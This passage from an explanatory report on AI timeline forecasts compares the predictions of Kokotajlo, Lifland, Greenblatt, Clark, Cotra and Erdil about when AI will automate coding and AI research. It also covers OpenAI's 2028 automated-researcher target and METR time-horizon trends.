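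AI Futures also extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the group published in 2025. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By August 2026, the group judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. But if AI progress depends on advances that the scenario places too early, the pace so far is a poor predictor of later progress.

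Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035 from the model, then lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for what it leaves out. All three forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay automation beyond the forecast dates.

Research taste is an important uncertainty in predicting when AI will automate anything beyond coding. The group cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The work was unpublished when the group cited it, and tasks with checkable answers leave out much of what makes taste difficult in practice. If the result also held for open questions, people would have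 less reason to keep choosing the experiments themselves, and the argument for expecting a long gap between automated coding and automated research would be weaker.

#### Why Clark and Greenblatt differ

In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because agents had completed software projects he hadn't expected them to manage yet. He calls his guesses unstable, and he mostly leaves out the possibility of aggressive government action to slow AI.

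Clark's figure for the same date is more than twice as high, perhaps partly because the two use different definitions. A frontier model might train a decent successor on its own, while a company's researchers, working with the same model, would train a much better one. That would satisfy Clark's definition, but dismissing the researchers would slow the company by far more than the 5% that Greenblatt allows.

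They also disagree about how much invention research needs. Clark thinks AI advances mostly when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. He thinks AI could do this engineering without radical new ideas, but that some creativity is still necessary, which is why he gives only a 30% chance for 2027. Greenblatt agrees that much progress needs few new ideas, but he puts more weight on research taste, where he thought AI was several years behind the best experts.

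Several findings from 2026 support Greenblatt's caution, especially the agents' weak results in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval. These tests are few and newer models have already replaced the ones tested, so the findings cast more doubt on AI research being automated in 2027 than in the 2030s. Clark has said he will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028.

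#### OpenAI's target

OpenAI wants "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described this as a system that can carry out larger research projects autonomously. Newman called the target inconsistent with the trend and thought OpenAI could meet it only with a major breakthrough.

The trend has since moved closer to OpenAI's target. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double 5.75 times between April 2026 and March 2028, growing from 16 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of one person's work. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach only 156 hours, just short of a month. On the faster trend, OpenAI's system might complete half of the projects that take one researcher five months, if those projects resembled METR's test tasks.

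### How the forecasts of 2023 have fared

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, debated many of the same points in 2023. *AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues) gives their median estimates for when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that an AI able to work like a remote engineer at ten times human speed could make research there about ten times faster, even if people remained the scientists. Cotra agreed that coding was the most likely route to a sudden acceleration, but she thought that companies would need time to fit such systems into their work and that the first AI engineers would bring less than a tenfold gain. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast is closer to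 what she expected, though the agents of 2026 are still less capable than the engineer Kokotajlo imagined.

Erdil expected AI to be useful but not to transform the economy within ten years. In his median scenario, AI systems of the early 2030s might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code and have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. He was too cautious about mathematics. He guessed that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but it did so in 2025, and several systems got full marks in July 2026. But his description of poor research intuitions still fits the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

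Kokotajlo sketched a scenario slightly faster than his own median to find out what would change the others' minds. In late 2025, people would treat AI agents like co-workers, and some would claim that researchers at AI companies were about twice as productive. In early 2026, AI would do nearly all the research at one company while people watched the results improve, and superintelligence would follow that autumn.

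Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 90% if events reached the late-2025 stage, Cotra at 75% and Erdil at 30%. Developments at AI companies in 2026 look a lot like that stage. The next stage had not arrived by August 2026, when Anthropic placed none of its research at the fully autonomous level. Erdil would have raised his estimate to 95% if the next stage had arrived and the AI could do all the work of running an AI company. If it could do only the research, he might hardly have changed his estimate.

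Cotra's timelines shortened substantially over the next year or so, mainly because agents improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had also expected that by then an agent could book flights and do simple shopping. Habryka and colleagues report that she was surprised AI was so much more useful to programmers than to everyone else. If companies had also been slow to use agents in their own research, the better scores on these tasks would have been a weaker reason to expect early automation.

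Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, moved his median for the full automation of remote work from 2063 to around 2045. Kokotajlo's median has moved later. In 2023 it was 2027, while in August 2026 a reader of the group's update put Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks around the start of 2029.
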